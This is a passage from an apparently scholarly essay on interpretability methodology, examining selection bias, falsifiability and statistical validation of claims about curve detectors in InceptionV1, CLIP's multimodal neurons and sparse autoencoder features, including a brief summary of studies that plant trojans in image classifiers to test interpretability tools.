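Generality may also be harder to establish in a transformer, which cuts the image into a grid of patches. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits neatly inside a patch. If the curve features have the same limitation, they would miss some curves that InceptionV1 detects anywhere in the image.

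The recurring unit here is a learned feature, not a neuron. The same researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated a random mixture of neurons and learned features for interpretability without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Someone who looked for curve detectors only among this transformer's neurons might have concluded that it had none.

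Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every version of CLIP they examined. They also looked at an earlier model from the same project, trained to predict the text word by word instead of matching images with captions, and its features seemed similar. The neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues found in GPT-J are multimodal in a different sense, so they are not a close replication. Someone who trained a new CLIP model could reasonably expect multimodal neurons, but would mostly have to guess which people and countries they would represent.

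## From one chosen feature to a claim about the whole network

Researchers did not pick the ten curve detectors or the Spider-Man neuron at random. The curve group chose curves because they suited an argument with sceptics, and Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man neuron, neuron 244, while looking through each neuron's top images. Generalizing from these neurons to others is therefore risky, even within the same network. How researchers choose a neuron also affects how far we can trust the evidence that led them to it.

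### Picking from 2,560 neurons

Suppose that no neuron in CLIP's last convolutional layer had a meaning, but that 1 per cent of meaningless neurons happened to have top images that seemed to share a theme. Someone who looked through all 2,560 neurons would expect to find

$$2{,}560\times 0.01\approx 26$$

convincing ones, enough to fill an article. The chance of finding none would be less than one in a hundred billion.

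How much this matters depends on how many neurons have a meaning. If half of them do, and all of those pass the visual check, the search finds 1,280 real cases and about 13 false ones. If only ten neurons do, about 70 per cent of those that pass the check are false positives. Readers therefore need to know roughly how common meaningful neurons are before deciding how far to trust a chosen one, and they can't learn that from a showcase.

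Testing a chosen neuron on new images removes most of the problem, because a neuron that looked good by luck on one set will probably not look good on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of features in language models, used 60 per cent of its 1,200 passages to train sparse autoencoders, 20 per cent to select features and the rest to judge them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature that correlates with a concept only a "candidate". The feature becomes "validated" if it passes on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" if interventions on it also have the expected effects. By these definitions, neuron 244 was a candidate when Petrov and Goh found it.

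Another remedy is a stricter threshold. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) looks for features that track the motion of a ball, and divides the permitted error rate by the total number of features, including the many that never fire for the ball. For 2,560 neurons and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, each neuron would have to pass a test that a meaningless neuron passes about once in 51,000 tries. This correction works for a statistical test but not for the judgement that a set of pictures looks like Spider-Man, because nobody has measured how often that judgement is wrong.

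Ranking features by a score doesn't avoid the problem either, since the score may favour something odd. When the researchers behind *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ranked features by how often they fired, every one of the "most interpretable" features had "the" as its top word. Another score compares how common a word is when the feature fires with how common it is overall. Suppose a feature fires $m$ times in a text of $N$ words, and those include all $k$ occurrences of a rare word. The score is then

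$$\frac{k/m}{k/N}=\frac{N}{m}.$$

The number of times the word appears cancels out of the score. A feature that fires ten times in 100,000 words scores 10,000 whether the word appears ten times or once, so features that rarely fire rank higher.

*Distill* lists three anonymous reviews of Goh and colleagues' article, but peer review is a weak safeguard against selection because reviewers mostly judge the examples that authors show them. The team also put its neurons in Microscope, an online tool where anyone can look up a neuron's optimized images and top photographs. This probably helped more, because a sceptic could at least see what the article had left out.

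### How many of the seven arguments are separate

A second test also helps against lucky finds, but only if it can fail for different reasons. The chance that a meaningless neuron passes tests $A$ and $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

If the second test is independent of the first and also passes 1 per cent of meaningless neurons, the expected number of lucky finds falls from 26 to about 0.26. If half of the meaningless neurons that pass the first test also pass the second, 13 remain. If all of them pass both tests, all 26 remain and look better supported than before.

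The seven arguments that Olah and colleagues gave for the curve detectors overlap in several places:

| Argument | Where an error could come from |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | They show only what excites the neuron most |
| Photographs | Other things, such as clock numerals, accompany curves |
| Drawn curves | The experimenters chose which shapes to draw |
| Rotated photographs | They start from photographs that excite the neuron, numerals included |
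| Weights into the neuron | The reading relies on labels for earlier neurons |
| Weights out of the neuron | The reading relies on labels for later neurons |
| Hand-built copy | It follows the reading of the incoming weights, and the test used drawn curves |

The labels for earlier and later neurons come largely from optimized images and photographs, so the last three arguments still depend on that evidence. If the "early curve detectors" in mixed3a detected something else, the account of the weights and the design of the copy would both be wrong. The copy in *Curve Circuits* works, however, which makes a gross mistake of this kind unlikely.

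The number of separate arguments also depends on the claim. The optimized images, the drawn arcs and the weights are all evidence against the idea that 3b:379 detects clock numerals, for mostly different reasons. But most of the arguments would not reveal a rare, weak response to fur. The group chose the rotated photographs because they already excited the neuron, and the builder of the copy had no reason to include such a response. Only the weights leading into the neuron and photographs that excite it weakly could reveal the response.

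If each argument had a 10 per cent chance of supporting a wrong account, seven independent arguments would all do so once in ten million cases, but two would do so once in a hundred. The curve group wrote that they are unlikely to be missing something big when every perspective leads to the same account. That seems right, but the agreement is much weaker evidence that the neuron has no small second function.

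### Fifty neurons from CLIP

Unlike the curve group, Goh and colleagues gave a count that bears on how typical interpretable neurons are. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 38 (76 per cent) interpretable. They classed another nine (18 per cent) as polysemantic but with facets they could interpret, and three (6 per cent) as uninterpretable so far.

They gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent for the first figure. It follows from the standard formula for a proportion:

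$$0.76\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times0.24}{50}}\approx0.76\pm0.12.$$

The square root is the standard error, roughly how far the share in a sample of 50 tends to fall from the share in the whole layer. For a layer of 2,560 neurons, the interval runs from about 1,640 to 2,250 interpretable neurons. This range is wide, but it supports the team's claim that a majority of these neurons seem to be interpretable. The formula assumes a random sample, and the article doesn't describe how the team chose the 50 neurons.

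The bigger weakness is that the interval doesn't allow for mistaken judgements. In its preliminary look at the layer, the team used optimized images and the photographs and printed words that most activated each neuron. It apparently judged the 50 neurons from the same material, which doesn't show their weaker responses.

We can work out how much mistaken judgements would matter. Let $t$ be the true share of interpretable neurons, and suppose the judges recognize all of them but also accept a share $f$ of the others. The share they report is $q=t+f(1-t)$, which gives

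$$t=\frac{q-f}{1-f}.$$

With $q=0.76$, the true share of interpretable neurons would be 72 per cent if the false acceptance rate were 14 per cent, and 52 per cent if it were 50 per cent. If the false acceptance rate were 76 per cent, the result would be compatible with there being no interpretable neurons.

These rates are plausible, since annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study found patterns in 14 per cent of the random lists and 82 per cent of the lists for random directions. The rate for CLIP may well differ. The team could have measured it by mixing 50 random directions into the sample without telling the judges which were which. I would guess that most of the 38 neurons would survive that comparison, but the published figure doesn't establish this.

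Even a neuron correctly judged interpretable may have the wrong label. The figure also covers only the last convolutional layer, so it provides little evidence about the earlier layers that feed into these neurons.

### Understanding a neuron at a glance

The curve group expected to spend a week on the ten detectors but spent months. They acknowledged that this might seem to doom any plan to reverse-engineer a whole network, but replied that learning the basics is much quicker. In their experience, they could usually see the main function of a family of neurons at a glance from optimized images and photographs, and they said they had understood the basics of the curve detectors when they first saw them. On this view, the months of work added detail and confidence but didn't change the answer.

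The first impression of the curve neurons was confirmed, but one case doesn't show how often first impressions are right, especially when the group picked curves partly because they are easy to study. The ten neurons are also nearly rotated copies of one another, so they count as closer to one success than ten. Even ten successes with unrelated neurons would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent, since $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$.

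The other cases are mixed. Drawn curves had given a misleading impression of 4a:406, and photographs corrected it, which tends to support the group's trust in photographs. The Africa neuron is evidence against that trust, because the images that activated it most strongly suggested an incomplete account of what it responds to.

A researcher could test the claim directly by writing down a first-glance label for each of 30 randomly chosen neurons, then labelling images across each neuron's full range of activation. The three plots for CLIP used about 500 images per neuron, so 30 neurons would need about 15,000 image labels, which is a lot for one person but manageable for a group of paid annotators.

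### Structure too elaborate to be luck

Cherry-picked evidence can still be good evidence. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) gives the example of Robert Hooke, who saw cells through an early microscope. The cells would have been just as real if he had also examined hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn argue that some patterns are so elaborate that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced them, which they call the "signal of structure". One of their examples is the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors.

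An invented example helps show when this argument works. Suppose each weight in a 5 by 5 grid is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that a grid matches one particular pattern of signs is $2^{-25}$, or about one in 34 million. But if a researcher can look through 100,000 grids and would find any of 1,000 patterns meaningful, about three grids will match by chance. A single arc of positive weights could therefore be due to chance.

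The set of sixteen grids connecting four early curve detectors to four later ones is much harder to find by chance. If rotation makes four grids determine the other twelve, then $12\times25=300$ signs have to agree, and the chance of that with random signs is about one in $10^{90}$. There are fewer than $10^{21}$ ways to pick four neurons in order from each of the two layers, so even searching all of them would almost certainly not turn up such a set by accident. The true odds are less extreme, because the real grids match only approximately and neighbouring weights are probably not independent, but the conclusion would hold even if the odds were far less extreme.

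I think this establishes that InceptionV1 contains an organized set of connections among these neurons, regardless of how many other weights the group looked at first.

The argument is weaker about function. Olah and Jermyn seem to accept this when they write that people could still argue over the interpretation. The case that these neurons detect curves still depends mainly on the drawn arcs and angles.

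The argument doesn't show whether the chosen feature is typical. It holds no matter how many other features the researcher examined and left out, so it isn't evidence of what those features were like.

Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure must not come from somewhere else. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer, look detailed mainly because the original image is detailed. The same worry applies to much of the evidence from CLIP. The photographs and comics that excite neuron 244 are full of structure, but that structure comes from the people who made them. The remaining fact to explain is that one neuron responds to all of them, but a small set of pictures is much easier to match by chance than 300 weights.

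CLIP's "atlas" of emotions is a less obvious case. Goh and colleagues made it by summarizing the vision neurons' contributions to each emotion word with a small number of factors. Two factors roughly reproduced the axes that psychologists use for mood, pleasantness and arousal, and seven nearly reproduced a familiar list of basic emotions. But each calculation starts from the language side's representation of the word, and language models already represent "sad" and "lonely" similarly, so the atlas's structure may come largely from the language side. Running the same analysis on the language side alone would show how much the vision neurons add.

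### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. They argue that a vivid image of what one neuron prefers encourages people to assume that the image represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron represents the network.

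Each assumption can fail. A neuron may respond to images of random static even though its optimized image is a plain grey square. Removing a language model's well-known "sentiment neuron" had minimal impact on the model's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks in a way that discouraged neurons from specializing in particular categories, and found that the networks largely didn't need specialized neurons and sometimes did better without them. Their experiment concerned selectivity for whole categories, such as one breed of dog, so it doesn't directly apply to curves.

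They show what they want instead by strengthening one hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable but weak, because such neurons might exist without mattering. A better version is that removing these neurons will lower accuracy.

Their strongest proposed experiment uses curves. If the network relies on individual curve neurons, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective that neuron is. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves across several neurons should do more damage than removing any single neuron. This is a good experiment, and it is more interesting now than in 2020 because of the evidence that mixed3b's curve detectors are parts of a continuous loop. Requiring a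 proportional drop seems too strict, though, because later layers may partly compensate for the loss.

By this standard, the claim that the network uses its curve detectors is still underdeveloped. But Leavitt and Morcos allow that finding something can be informative when there was strong reason to doubt it existed. In 2020 many researchers doubted that meaningful neurons existed, so a well-documented example was worth having. The group also went well beyond showing an attractive picture, because it made claims that tests with drawn arcs and angles could have refuted. The criticism applies more strongly to the CLIP article, which gives most of its neurons a label but reports no test that the label could have failed.

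*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a more recent assessment, is somewhat more favourable to the field. It finds that causal and mechanistic studies meet the standard better, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. It still calls for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. Such criteria would have helped the curve study. Nobody had specified beforehand what share of 3b:379's output should come from curves, so it was hard to tell whether 55 per cent counted as success.

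### Finding flaws that someone else planted

Another response is to test whether an interpretation helps people do a useful task. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues complain that evaluations of interpretability tools are mostly ad hoc, and cite earlier arguments for testing on useful tasks. They planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier. Each one makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears, and each trigger was a small patch, a visual style or an ordinary object. People then looked at images produced by an interpretability tool and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

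With the best tool, they were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a later contest in which one entry set a new record with an improved way of generating adversarial patches. The contest also asked entrants to discover four secret trojans by any method.

In this design, the person who plants the flaw decides what the tool has to find, so the tool's developer can't pick an easy example afterwards, and there is a correct answer to compare with. But networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary features. The competition's organizers describe the benchmark as a basic sanity check.

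An explanation's usefulness is also separate from its truth. A rough label may be enough to find a flaw, as it was for the typographic attacks inspired by CLIP's neurons, while even a perfectly accurate account of 3b:379 may never help anyone fix a classifier. A poor score on planted flaws would be a good reason to stop using a tool in safety checks, but not to doubt that 3b:379 detects curves.

### Scoring features by the thousand

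Language models can write and test descriptions of neurons, so researchers no longer have to choose between studying ten neurons in depth and looking quickly at the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats each description as a hypothesis that should predict when a feature fires on new examples, including difficult ones that only resemble what the description covers. It also describes a test for whether one description fits unrelated features equally well. That test would be useful for CLIP, which has several neurons for fictional universes. "Superheroes and comics" might describe neuron 244 accurately without distinguishing it from another neuron.

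A common score is the chance that a judge who has only the description ranks an example that activates the feature above one that doesn't:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x^{+})>s(x^{-})\big).$$

Here $s$ is the judge's rating, $x^{+}$ is an activating example and $x^{-}$ is an inactive one. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this score with sensible precautions. Two language models each write descriptions for the other to test, and the test examples come from different articles and cover the full range of activation. In some of the inactive examples, a similar feature fires. The researchers test the 100 features whose removal does the most damage and 100 random ones, to compare important features with typical ones.

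*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does something similar for images. It tests 1,000 randomly chosen features, using five pairs of images for each. A model receives an explanation of the feature and predicts which image in each pair activates it more, which is close to the task Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people. But the researchers first discard features that fire almost always or almost never, respond more to backgrounds, or lack enough suitable pairs. The average score therefore covers only the remaining features, which may be easier to explain than the rest.

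Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses lucky finds with a statistical method. For 512 highly active features in a small language model, Enkhbayar generated decoys, artificial variables that imitate the features' correlations with one another but carry no extra information about whether a film review is positive. A classifier then used features and decoys together. If $\beta_j$ is its weight on a feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on that feature's decoy, the feature's score is

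$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

Decoys should beat useless features about as often as they lose to them, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are luck. Enkhbayar chose the lowest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{W_j\ge\tau\}}\le0.1.$$

This selected 129 features, so at most 11 others can have scored below their decoys by the same margin. On average, at most about a tenth of the features selected this way should be false positives, provided the decoys imitate the features well. The decoys may not do so, because the method assumes that activations are normally distributed, and a sparse autoencoder's activations are mostly zero.

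Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75 per cent represent noise or spurious correlations. A feature that responds to French place names would fail this test because it doesn't help tell good reviews from bad ones, but it could still have a clear meaning. The method controls for selection only for one task that someone has already labelled.

The result that most challenges this approach comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026), which compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had either their features' directions or their activation patterns fixed at random values. The trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and the restricted ones 0.87. The gap was just as small when the researchers used a few features to classify inputs (0.72 and 0.69), and it slightly reversed when they edited features to change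 the model's output (0.72 and 0.73). On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

A score of 0.90 would have looked like excellent evidence without the 0.87 beside it. Olah and Jermyn had warned that a measurement can be precise without tracking the property researchers care about. They said promising summary figures for a new training method had misled them until they looked at the features. Their warning applies equally to judgements by eye, including the 76 per cent for CLIP, which had no baseline. Scoring a random sample of RN50x4's neurons alongside random directions from the same layer would provide one.
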